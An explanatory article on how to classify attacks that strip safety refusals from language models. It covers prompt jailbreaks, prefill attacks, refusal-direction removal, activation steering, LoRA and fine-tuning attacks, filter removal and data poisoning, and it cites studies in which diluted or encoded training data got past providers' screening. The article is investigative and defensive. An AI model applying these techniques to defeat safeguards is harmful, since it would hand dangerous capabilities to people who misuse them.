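# How to classify attacks that remove safety refusals from language models

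## What a refusal is and where it comes from

Large language models are programs that answer text with text. Developers train most of them to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. A refusal is a reply that declines such a request. People defeat refusals by wording a request manipulatively, training the model further, editing its internal numbers, or planting material in data that somebody else will use for training. Classifying an attack means working out which of these methods was used, and the harmful answer itself often doesn't help with this.

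Suppose Ana and Ben each obtain the same dangerous instructions. Ana uses a manipulative prompt on an unmodified commercial chatbot, while Ben downloads an altered copy of a model and simply asks. Ana's chatbot will still refuse the next person who asks plainly, and its developer can tighten the safeguards or close her account. Neither step would affect Ben's copy, which will answer anyone who runs it for as long as somebody keeps the file. Blame in Ana's case falls on the user and the provider, while in Ben's it also extends to whoever altered the copy and whoever passed it on.

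Ana's route works in practice. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, released *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on covert tests of widely used chatbots. According to Brinsa's *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026), the investigators asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with violence and with damaging infrastructure, and all four refused. Prewritten prompts from published research also failed. The investigators then improvised, and in under 12 hours per platform they got information from each chatbot that GAO judged viable for planning an attack. They used ordinary subscriber accounts, so they could not alter the models.

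### How training produces a refusal

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers learned in training. The program that runs the model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens and the weights to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

The prompt is the text a user supplies. The company that runs the service usually puts other text, called the system instructions, before the prompt, for example to make the model act as a bank's assistant and discuss nothing else. Both reach the model as tokens and leave its weights unchanged. The model prioritizes the system instructions only to the extent that it was trained to.

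Developers set a model's weights in stages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the training of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model for following instructions, as its example. The longest stage is pre-training, in which the model processes an enormous amount of text and the training software adjusts the weights to better predict each next token. An earlier GAO report on generative AI put training sets at millions to trillions of data points and found that commercial developers disclosed little about theirs. The model learns grammar and facts from this text, including a good deal about poisons and malicious software. Pre-training does not teach the model to refuse consistently. If a model that has only been pre-trained receives a dangerous question, it continues the text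 in whatever way its training data makes likely, which may be an answer or another question.

Next, the developer fine-tunes the model on a much smaller set of examples, each pairing a request with a good reply. Some of the requests are harmful, and for those the good reply is a refusal. Each of these examples shifts the weights a little, making refusals more likely after harmful requests, including requests that were not in the examples.

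Training on human preferences refines the habit. People compare replies to the same request and choose the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a separate reward model, which gives each reply a score r. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores mean even odds, and a much higher score for A means a person would almost certainly prefer it. The developer then adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. If people preferred refusals to requests for a weapon and straight answers to questions about household bleach, the weights come to reflect both preferences.

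None of this reliably deletes what the model learned in pre-training. Unless the developer kept dangerous text out of the pre-training data, a refusal is a tendency added to a model that still has the dangerous knowledge, so an attacker can extract that knowledge without supplying any.

Refusal is also only a tendency. In *BioTIER*, a test of refusals in biology, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) asked 52 models 398 questions that a model should refuse for general users, repeating each question ten times. For only ten of the questions did every model refuse at least seven times out of ten, and for only four did every model refuse all ten times. An unaltered model may therefore give a single harmful answer by chance, without any attack.

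Testers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. Marshall and colleagues had three other models vote on whether a reply contained the specific content requested. They counted a reply that did as an answer even if it came with warnings, and a reply with only generic or related information as a refusal, even if it looked polite and forthcoming.

### Refusals by the model and blocks by a filter

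Companies that run language models for the public often add filters, which are separate programs that check the user's message, the model's reply, or both. These programs are often smaller models themselves. When a filter blocks a message or reply, the user may see a notice or nothing at all. This looks much like a refusal, but the language model may never have received the message, or may have written a full answer that the filter blocked.

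Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which launched a safety index, distinguishes refusals by the model from refusals at the API, the interface through which other software reaches a company's model. The firm tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, including any filters. It runs open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines without safety classifiers. Both setups are a fair imitation of what a determined person would face. A proprietary model's refusal rate can therefore include refusals by its filters, while an open-weight model's rate counts only refusals by the model itself.

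Other tests combine the model's own refusals with blocks by a provider's safety system. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, uses the BioTIER questions and counts as a refusal any response that a provider's safety system blocked, along with any successful call that returned no content. The combined number is the right one for measuring whether dangerous information gets out, but it can't be used to tell whether a model has begun to answer because the model itself changed or because the safety system stopped blocking its responses.

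Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is the clearest example. Marshall and colleagues tested it in May 2026 and again on 2 July, with identical questions and grading. Its score on the questions it should refuse rose from 45.5% to 73.5%. Almost all of its refusals in July came from the API, compared with none in May, so the higher score may not mean that the model itself had learned more caution. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), from SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, attributes the change to a new or stricter layer of safeguards around the model. This is a strong inference, but one made from outside. Once a filter stops a request, an outside tester cannot see whether the model would have declined by itself.

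Filters can also become less strict. SecureBio found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of benign and borderline biology questions on 29 October 2026 and 56.7% a week later, while its score on dangerous questions stayed near 99%. Over about a month, the refusal score of xAI's Grok 4.7 on dangerous questions fell from 88.5% to about 80%. SecureBio traced both changes to how often the API blocked requests. The likelier cause of Grok's falling score is therefore that xAI adjusted its own filter, though an investigator who saw only the score might suspect tampering.

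Account controls are another safeguard, but they act more slowly. According to Brinsa, GAO's investigators had finished their tests and already had their answers when one company suspended their covert account. Two other companies deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and GAO could not tell whether safeguards or errors were responsible.

### Hosted models and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users send and receive text through a website or an API. The provider keeps the weights, chooses the filters and can change either at any time without notice.

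Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, run it privately, train it further or edit its weights. The download includes the effects of the developer's refusal training but not the developer's filters, so a copy runs without filters unless the person running it installs some. The developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Marshall and colleagues tested how often models refuse dangerous questions, and every open-weight model ranked in the lower half. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, refused 47.1%, compared with 96.4% for the leading hosted model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Better training at Anthropic doesn't explain the whole gap, because the test counts API blocks as refusals, and hosted models can have filters that model weights alone don't include.

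Fine-tuning services, which some providers offer, fall between the two arrangements. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private version of a hosted model on them and serves it to that customer. The customer never holds the weights but influences them, usually for ordinary reasons such as teaching the model a company's house style. A hosted model's weights may therefore not be the ones its developer released.

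### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen data, knowledge or behaviour and keeps the rest. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning methods, describes the task using a forget set, which is the data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which is the data on which the model should maintain its performance.

Keeping the rest is part of the definition, since a developer could make any model forget anything by filling its weights with random numbers. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, write the aim of most methods as making a weighted sum small:

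J = λ_f L_f + λ_r L_r + γΩ

Here L_f measures how far the method still is from removing the target, L_r measures the damage to performance on the retained data, and Ω penalises movement away from the original weights. λ_f, λ_r and γ set how much each part counts. In the strictest sense, the method succeeds if the resulting weights follow the same probability distribution as weights from a training run that never included the forgotten data. Matching answers on a set of test questions is not enough. Since retraining a large model for comparison is rarely practical, Xu and colleagues also propose a looser test, which requires little remaining influence of the target, enough retained usefulness, and little change elsewhere, all judged against limits declared in advance.

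The purposes of unlearning are usually protective, and *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists privacy, copyright and safety. For example, a person may want their data removed from a model, or a developer may want a model to lose dangerous knowledge. *ConceptGuard* argues that attackers can get round refusal training, whereas unlearning aims to remove the underlying capability. It treats unlearning as a candidate solution but adds that current methods may only obscure the knowledge.

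*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods by whether they are meant to remove knowledge or to suppress its effects on behaviour. Refusal training belongs in the second group. Xu and colleagues warn that a refusal alone does not establish that knowledge has been removed. A model that declines a question may still be able to answer it, which helps explain why attacks can succeed.

### A notation for attacks

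Four things decide what a user sees, and a short notation keeps them apart. The model draws a reply y from the probability distribution

P(y | x, s; θ)

where x is the user's input, including earlier turns of the conversation, s is the system instructions and θ is the weights. The reply may then have to pass a filter g. The user receives g(x, y), which is simply y if the filter lets the reply through and a block notice if it does not. Some filters judge x alone and stop the request before the model draws any reply. Where nobody has installed a filter, g(x, y) = y.

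| Symbol | Meaning | Who controls it on a hosted model | Who controls it on a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | the user's input | the user | the user |
| s | the system instructions | the provider, or a business building on the service | whoever runs the copy |
| θ | the weights | the provider, and in part the customers of a fine-tuning service | whoever runs the copy |
| g | the filter | the provider | whoever runs the copy, if they install one |

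In a refusal by the model, y itself declines. In a filter block, y may be a complete answer that g held back.

An attack changes one or more of x, s, θ and g. Ana changed the input to x′ and sampled a reply from P(y | x′, s; θ), leaving the developer's weights unchanged. Ben kept the plain question and sampled from P(y | x, s; θ′), where θ′ is the altered weights, and he probably had no filter to get past. Data poisoning also produces a θ′, but the attacker may never touch the weights, because the developer unknowingly changes them by training on the planted examples. Combined attacks are to be expected, since an attacker who must get past both a model's training and a filter may need a different method for each.

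The ordinary vocabulary mixes effects with methods. "Unlearning" refers to the loss of something the model had, while "fine-tuning" is a method that can add a refusal habit or destroy one. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) uses both words for one experiment, calling the result refusal unlearning and the method fine-tuning.

"Jailbreak" can mean an input or an outcome. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, uses it for the input, which is what a person types. It reports how well safeguards hold against "jailbreak attacks" of one or several turns, and calls a successful attack a "break". *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, uses the word for the outcome when it discusses what it would cost to "reliably jailbreak" a model into assisting with an attack. Standards bodies have their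 own definitions.

The three words can therefore all describe the same attack. Somebody who fine-tunes a downloaded model until it stops refusing has also made it unlearn refusal and produced what many people would call a jailbroken model. An incident form that allowed only one of the three words would leave out two true descriptions. Asking which of x, s, θ and g had changed would give a single answer for this attack, θ.

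## Finding out what the attacker changed

The first step in classifying a case is to find what differs between the system that gave the harmful answer and the same system before the attack. The difference may be in the input x, the system instructions s, the weights θ, the filter g, the model's internal signals or its training data.

To work out the next token, the program runs the text through a stack of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. These numbers are the internal signals that researchers call activations, written h here. The program discards them when the reply is complete. Training produced the weights from the training data, D.

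Every attack changes the activations, h, in some sense, since a manipulative prompt produces different activations from a plain request. The test therefore counts h as changed only if someone interfered with the computation itself, so that the same text and weights give different activations. Data poisoning needs a similar rule. The record should list the training data, D, first and then the weights, θ, which the developer's own training changed.

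| What changed | Access needed | Does the effect outlast the conversation? | Does it reach other users? | Can the provider undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, x | An account, or control of a document the model will process | No | No, though others can copy the prompt | Nothing needs repair; the provider can block the prompt or the account |
| System instructions, s | The account that sets them, or control of the machine | Yes, until someone restores them | Yes, everyone who uses that product | Yes if hosted; no on a downloaded copy |
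| Internal signals, h | Control of the program that runs the model | Only while the altered program is in use | Yes, everyone that program serves | Yes if hosted; no on a downloaded copy |
| Weights, θ | A copy of the weights, or a fine-tuning service | Yes | Yes, everyone who uses the altered version | Yes if hosted, by withdrawing that version; no on a downloaded copy |
| Training data, D | A way to plant or alter data that someone else will train on | Yes, once training has used it | Yes, everyone who uses the resulting model | In part: deleting the data does not repair a trained model, so the developer must retrain it or go back to an earlier version |
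| Filter, g | Control of the provider's settings, or of the machine | Yes, until someone switches it back on | Yes, everyone behind that filter | Yes if hosted; no on a downloaded copy |

The row for system instructions (s) applies only if somebody rewrote them, for example an intruder in a company's account. A prompt that persuades the model to ignore its instructions changes x, because the text of the instructions stays the same. A customer who builds on an API usually writes the instructions anyway and can put the manipulation there, but this affects only that customer's own product.

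### Access and change are separate questions

Vassilev and colleagues list four capabilities an attacker may have. Query access lets an attacker send requests to a model. Resource control lets them alter documents or web pages that the model will process while in use. Training data control lets them insert or modify training examples, and model control lets them change the weights, either through a public fine-tuning service or because the weights are openly available. An attacker with resource control changes x, as an ordinary user does, but the person whose request triggers the harmful reply may not know about the change.

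Knowing what access an attacker had narrows down what they could have changed, but doesn't establish what they did change. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), a paper on defences, makes the common distinction between black-box attackers, who can only send prompts and observe the output, and white-box attackers, who also have the weights and internal states. A white-box attacker may still leave the weights unchanged. Vassilev and colleagues describe searches that use a model's internals to find effective inputs, and inputs found on an open-weight model sometimes work on hosted ones too. If somebody searches on a downloaded model and then sends the resulting prompt to a commercial chatbot, they have changed the chatbot's input, x, but not its weights.

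*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) follows the same principle. It sorts 2,521 distinct attacks from 932 security papers by target and technique. It classifies attacks generated by a program according to what the program produced, regardless of how it searched for them.

### Prompt jailbreaks

A prompt jailbreak replaces the input x with another input, x′, that gets an answer the model would have refused to give if asked plainly. Nothing else changes, so the next conversation starts from the same model with the same safeguards. Products that save notes between conversations are a partial exception, since a saved note can bring back the manipulative text. A prompt that works can spread quickly, but each new user has to send it again, which gives the provider another chance to stop it.

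Vassilev and colleagues group handwritten jailbreaks by the weakness they exploit. Some, such as role-play, create a conflict between two trained behaviors, typically following instructions and refusing harmful requests. Others put the request in a form that the model can process but that its refusal training barely covered, such as an uncommon language. Other jailbreaks come from automated search or from a second model that writes and revises prompts, and some spread a request over several turns, most of which look innocent on their own.

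The test gives the same result for all of these, which is useful because attack names are inconsistent. Iyer and colleagues found one well-known search method under 29 names in 376 papers. A record such as "x changed, over several turns" will still be clear after the attack's name has gone out of use.

### Refusal-direction removal

Refusal-direction removal, or abliteration, acts on the model itself. The activations at a given layer are a list of numbers, which can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. In many models, one direction in that space is closely linked to refusing. Any arrow can be split into a part along this direction and a part at right angles to it. The edit suppresses the first part and is meant to leave the second alone, so that the model keeps its fluency and knowledge but no longer produces the signal that usually leads to a refusal.

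The person running the model can suppress the signal each time the program computes it, which changes h, or edit the weights once so that the layers stop producing it, which changes θ. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) defines abliteration as an edit to the weights. The replies may look the same either way, but whoever edited the weights can pass the file on to people who don't know how the edit works. *Manipulate AI Model*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, describes direct manipulation of a model as a way for the attacker to make a persistent change.

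Neither version involves further training, so an investigator who looks for harmful training examples will find none, even though the weights may have changed.

The usual label for abliteration, "inference-time attack", is confusing. Inference means running a finished model, as opposed to training it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) use the label in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, although in their experiments they saved the change permanently into the weights. Iyer and colleagues define inference-time attacks as ones that go through the input interface and need no access to the weights. They still include the removal of refusal signals in their taxonomy because it happens while the model is running, but acknowledge that a stricter reading of their definition would exclude it.

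The label "inference-time" can thus mean that the attack involved no training, that it happened during a run, or that it came through the prompt. Someone who reads only that label in an incident report can't tell whether restarting the model would solve the problem. Comparing the saved weights with the developer's original would tell them. If the two files differ, the attacker's changes include the weights, θ.

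### Starting the model's reply for it

Some systems let the user write the opening of the model's reply and have the model continue from there, which developers call prefilling. *J-Anchor* (2026), a paper on defending against it, defines a prefill attack as one that fixes the first k tokens of the response. If ŷ₁ … ŷₖ are the fixed tokens, the model draws its first free token from

P(yₖ₊₁ | x, s, ŷ₁ … ŷₖ; θ)

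Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) argue in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that prefill attacks work because safety training often makes refusals likely immediately after a harmful prompt. A refusal is less likely once the reply has opened as though the model had agreed.

Researchers disagree about how to classify prefilling. Struppek and colleagues treat it as separate from both prompt jailbreaks and changes to the weights, because it leaves the user's prompt unchanged. *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) divides attacks into weight updates and input manipulation, and appears to count prefilling as input manipulation.

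Under the test, a forced opening also counts as a change to the input, x. Somebody supplies the text, the model processes it along with the rest of the conversation, and it has no effect on the next conversation. But Struppek and colleagues are right that the access differs. Anybody can ask a chatbot to begin its answer in a certain way, and the model may decline. Forcing the opening requires a system that lets the user write in the model's turn. A provider can remove that option for everyone at once, which it can't do with prompts in general, so the record should say "x, start of the reply".

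In February 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 without support for prefilling, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. Its guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* had recommended prefilling as an ordinary way to get a particular format or skip an introduction. *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a study of hidden objectives in models, tested prefilled responses on a Claude model because OpenAI's API did not support them.

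Nobody can remove prefilling, or writing the start of the model's reply, from a model that people run themselves. Struppek and colleagues tried 23 prefills on 50 open-weight models. When they counted a request as answered if any attempt succeeded, success approached 100% for nearly all the models and reached 75% even for Qwen3-Next Thinking, which was more resistant than most. Repetition explains some of this, since each request got 115 attempts. With the same number of attempts and no prefilling, DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful responses to 83% of the requests. The other large models resisted plain requests better, so prefilling clearly raises the success rate.

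Sampling settings are harder to classify. They control how the program picks a token after the model has computed the probabilities, and some make chosen tokens more or less likely, but they don't change the text, the weights or the activations. Vassilev and colleagues treat such settings as part of a user's level of query access, while Iyer and colleagues count direct suppression of tokens as an attack on model internals. None of the six rows in the table fits well. It is most practical to record the settings with x when a user sends them in a request, and with h when somebody has modified the program that runs the model. Some providers also restrict these settings. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a customer changes the main sampling settings from their defaults.

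### Altering internal signals without saving new weights

Suppose somebody downloads a model and runs it with a program that adjusts the activations at every step but never saves new weights. The test classifies this attack as h. The weights file still matches the developer's, and the model will refuse as before when run with an ordinary program.

Adjusting a model's activations can reduce refusals as much as a permanent edit can. Iyer and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Shu in which this method cut the refusal rate of Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model, from 82% to 2% on a set of harmful requests.

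Researchers often group changes to a model's activations with changes to its weights. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses "model tampering" for both, and *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has a single label for precise edits to weights, activations or representations. This grouping is reasonable for a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights, since anyone who can download them can make either kind of change. It is less helpful after an incident, because replacing the program that alters the activations ends that attack, while altered weights keep working wherever the file is copied.

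This case becomes unclear when the program applies the adjustment automatically every time it starts. Every user of that service then gets a model that doesn't refuse, for months if nobody notices, although the weights are unchanged. The answer is still h, but the entry for how long the effect lasts should say that the program reapplies the adjustment at every start, and not assume that the change ended with the first conversation.

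### Small add-on weight files

Most people who fine-tune a large model don't save a complete new copy of it. They use a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and stores the changes in a small separate file. The weights of a model are arranged in large grids. For a grid W, the program that runs the model uses

W′ = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow grid, A is a short, wide one, and multiplying them gives a grid of the same size as W. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. With B ten columns wide and A ten rows high, the two together contain only 20,000.

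The test classifies LoRA as an attack on the weights (θ), because the model computes its replies with the modified weights W′ instead of the original W. Che and colleagues classify it the same way. The original file is unaltered, so an investigator who checks only that file will wrongly conclude that nobody changed the weights.

Add-on files also differ from other changes to the weights in that they can affect only some requests and are easy to remove. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, a guide to its model-serving software, explains that an operator can load and unload them without restarting the machines that run the model. The documentation for vLLM, another such program, shows that a request can specify the add-on it uses, and that the server processes these requests in parallel with requests to the original model. One server could therefore refuse a question from one user and answer the same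 question from another a second later. That pattern looks like a prompt jailbreak, and telling the two apart requires a log of which add-on each request used.

### Switching off a filter

If somebody disables a filter, the test gives g. Disabling a filter on a hosted model requires control of the provider's systems or settings, so the person responsible is likely to be an employee, an intruder or a business customer with special permissions. If a user words a request so that the filter fails to recognise it, the user has changed x. The filter is still running and blocking other people's requests.

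On a downloaded model, the answer depends on whether a filter was installed to begin with. Struppek and colleagues point out that people who run a model locally can disable its external filters. If a company has installed a filter on its own copy and an employee removes it, g has changed. But if somebody downloads the weights and never installs a filter, nothing has changed, and the test gives no answer. Any harmful reply then comes from the model as its developer released it, which may be a serious problem with the release but is not evidence of an attack.

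Hong and colleagues use a broader category, "disabling safety mechanisms", which covers guardrails inside the model and includes cases where a technique for speeding up the model switches them off unnoticed. In this category, the word "filter" alone doesn't identify what was changed. The answer is θ or h if the safeguard was part of the weights or the computation, and g if it was a separate program.

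Providers' logs can help an investigator who knows what the labels mean. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes safety classifiers that run with the model, one for cybersecurity and one for biology. When a request is declined, the API's response includes the label "refusal" and the policy area, so the "refusals" in a log may be blocks by a classifier rather than refusals by the model. According to the same document, customers can have declined requests retried automatically on a different model, so a user may get an answer from a model they never chose. An investigator should find out which model wrote the reply before asking what changed in that model.

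### Six cases

The test is easier to judge on whole incidents. These six are invented.

1. *A manipulative prompt to a hosted model.* Ana, who used a manipulative prompt on a commercial chatbot, is the first case. She had an ordinary account, and the answer is x.

2. *Harmful examples sent to a fine-tuning service.* Carlos is a customer of a company that fine-tunes its hosted model to order. He uploads examples in which a model complies with harmful requests, and the company's system trains a private version on them. That version answers nearly anything he asks. The answer is θ.

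3. *Harmless-looking examples sent to break refusals.* Dina uses the same service for the same purpose, but none of her examples contains a harmful request or a harmful answer. She chose them because training on them wears down the habit of refusing. The answer is θ.

4. *A published model edited to stop refusing.* Emil downloads an open-weight model, removes its refusal direction, saves the new weights and publishes them under a new name. Ben's altered copy came from Emil. The answer is θ.

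5. *Refusals weakened by accident.* A travel company fine-tunes a model on its own correspondence so that it will write in the house style. Afterwards the model refuses far fewer harmful requests than before, which nobody at the company intended or checked. The answer is θ, and there is no attacker.

6. *Poisoned training data.* A software company plans to train its support assistant on conversations from a public forum. Farah, who has no connection with the company, posts conversations there that are designed to weaken the assistant's refusals. The company collects them and trains on them. The answer is D, followed by θ.

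Carlos's and Dina's cases differ from Farah's in whose model the attacker meant to change and who agreed to it, although all three supplied training data and one could argue that the cases belong together. A fine-tuning service lets its customers alter a version of the model, so Vassilev and colleagues count public fine-tuning services as model control. Farah had neither permission to alter the model nor access to the weights, so she could only plant material and wait for the company to use it.

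Fine-tuning services like the one Carlos and Dina used are becoming harder to get at OpenAI, which lists the creation of fine-tuning jobs by customers as restricted from 6 January 2027. *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's forum, quotes a notice that existing customers can start new jobs until then, and that models they have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. A model that somebody trained in 2026 to stop refusing could therefore outlast the service that produced it. Microsoft, by contrast, is letting current customers continue to fine-tune two older OpenAI models, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on a company blog.

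Four of the six cases have only θ as their answer, but the incidents are very different, and they may not behave alike in tests either. Che and colleagues ran 11 attacks on models that had been made to unlearn dangerous biology, then grouped the attacks by how well each did against the various models. Attacks of the same technical type mostly grouped together, but fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated text grouped with certain prompt attacks rather than with fine-tuning on biology papers, even though both kinds of fine-tuning change the weights. Those experiments concerned lost knowledge, not refusals, so they are only suggestive here. But for Carlos, Dina and the travel company, the useful differences are what the training examples contained and why somebody chose them, and the altered weights alone may show neither.

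## Checking what the training data contained and who supplied it

An investigator who has the training file can read the examples, but the reason for choosing them usually has to come from elsewhere.

| Training data | What a reader of the file would find | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | Harmful requests, with replies that comply | Carlos |
| Mixed or disguised | Harmful examples scattered among harmless ones, or written in code | None of the six |
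| Harmless, but chosen to break refusals | No harmful request and no harmful reply | Dina |
| Ordinary | Normal examples of the task the model is meant to do | The travel company |
| None | No file, because nobody trained anything | Ana, Emil |

Farah's case has no fixed place in the table, because the conversations she planted could be openly harmful, disguised or harmless.

### Openly harmful data

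Researchers tried openly harmful examples first. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned what was then the most capable open-weight model, using one graphics processor and less than $200. They tested it on 783 harmful requests, which GPT-4 generated from examples the researchers had written. The original model refused 618 and the altered one refused three. The altered model kept its general ability, scoring 63% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 62% before. The researchers counted refusals by searching the replies for stock phrases, which is a rough method, but the drop is large enough to leave little doubt about the result.

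In the same year, Qi and colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, which covered both deliberate attacks and accidental loss of safety. According to *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), its two main findings were that as few as ten adversarial examples could jailbreak a model, and that fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, also reduced refusals. Most later work on fine-tuning and refusals follows up one of these findings.

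### Mixed and disguised data

Companies that offer fine-tuning can screen what customers upload, so an attacker has a reason to hide the harmful part. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at FAR.AI (2025) tested how well this tactic works by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are hosted models, and an open-weight model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They scored the models with StrongREJECT, a test that combines whether a model answers a harmful request with how specific and convincing the answer is. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost everything, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%. Afterwards, all four scored above 80%.

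A model can score high without being dangerous. One version of the DeepSeek model scored over 93% and refused only 1.7% of requests, but when the researchers read its replies, they found that the training had made them much worse. They reported a different version, whose answers they had checked.

The full study, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, July 2025), tested nine hosted models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, though some only partially. OpenAI's service and Amazon's, which offered Claude 3 Haiku, both screened training data, but the researchers got past the screening by mixing a small number of harmful examples into harmless text. Google's service did no such screening, and the researchers also trained its models on harmful examples alone. This made Gemini 1.5 Flash about 50 percentage points more harmful than the mixture did, and Gemini 2.0 Flash 10 to 20 points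 more harmful, so diluting the harmful examples weakened the attack but did not prevent it.

The study's title refers to training a model to comply with a particular jailbreak prompt, which the attacker then uses on the finished model. The most effective version brought every model tested close to the maximum score of 1. Training on plain harmful examples had less effect, and GPT-4o scored about 0.35. Strong jailbreak prompts used without any training scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models. The attack changes the weights, θ, and then the input, x, so a record that lists only the prompt would omit the change to the weights, which is more lasting.

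Attackers can also disguise harmful training examples by encoding them. In *No, of course I can!*, Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran several training sets through OpenAI's moderation filter. It flagged 90% of an openly harmful set, 10% of an ordinary set, and none of a set whose harmful examples were encoded. An investigator who relied on the filter would have judged the encoded set less harmful than the ordinary one.

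These results show what the services accepted in 2025, and OpenAI has since narrowed access. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's page on products it is withdrawing, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026. Those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. People who train open-weight models on their own machines face no such restriction.

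### Harmless data chosen to break refusals

Dina's method can work on commercial services too. Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on altered but harmless examples, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from about 9% to 57%. On Claude 3 Haiku, the share rose from about 1% to 72%. OpenAI blocked the researchers' openly harmful training set but accepted the harmless one, and later paid the researchers a bounty for reporting the problem.

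Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Offset Learning* that the content of an example matters less than the change in behaviour it trains, which would explain why harmless examples can have this effect. A model sometimes refuses a harmless request. If training replaces that refusal with an answer, it pushes the model in the same direction as training on harmful requests does, and the change may spread to requests it should refuse.

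They tested the idea with a set of harmless examples built to produce this change. Llama Guard, a filter model from Meta, flagged none of these examples but all of an openly harmful set. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, and had a judge score its replies to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for explicit help. The model scored 1.13 after training on ordinary data, 2.82 after the specially built set and 4.64 after the openly harmful set. Compared with ordinary data, the harmless examples raised the score about half as much as the harmful ones did. The share of ordinary instructions the model refused barely changed, from 3.0% before to 3.5% after.

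The change in behaviour does not always spread to harmful requests. In one comparison, the original model refused 91% of the requests in one harmless training set and 94% in another. After training on the first set, it answered 69% of AdvBench's harmful requests, but after training on the second, it answered only 5%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the model could fit the training data through a narrow shortcut instead of changing its general tendency to refuse. They ran each condition once, so only large differences like this one provide much evidence. They also cannot tell in advance whether an arbitrary dataset offers such a shortcut, so a reader of Dina's file could not predict the damage either.

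### What 1,000 harmless examples did

In January 2026, Guo and colleagues measured the effect of altered harmless data on 16 models in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*. They took questions and answers from a version of Alpaca with about 52,000 examples and made the same kind of small change to every answer. They used 1,000 examples for 13 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-oss families. They used the full dataset for three hosted models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 nano, because the services did not let them retrain all the weights.

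Guo and colleagues tested each model on three sets of harmful requests: AdvBench, Sorry-Bench (440 requests in 44 categories) and HEx-PHI (330 in 11). Automated judges marked every reply as safe or unsafe, and the safety score is the percentage marked safe. The researchers also fine-tuned the open-weight models on the same source data without the alteration, using the same training settings. Comparing the two versions shows how much of the damage came from the alteration and how much from fine-tuning itself.

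| Safety score (%) | AdvBench | Sorry-Bench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 94.42 | 78.86 | 92.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain fine-tuning | 88.46 | 34.77 | 79.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, altered examples | 33.65 | 13.64 | 39.39 |
| Mean of 13 open-weight models, original | 95.5 | 77.3 | 90.8 |
| Mean of 13 open-weight models, plain fine-tuning | 74.2 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Mean of 13 open-weight models, altered examples | 43.3 | 27.6 | 43.4 |

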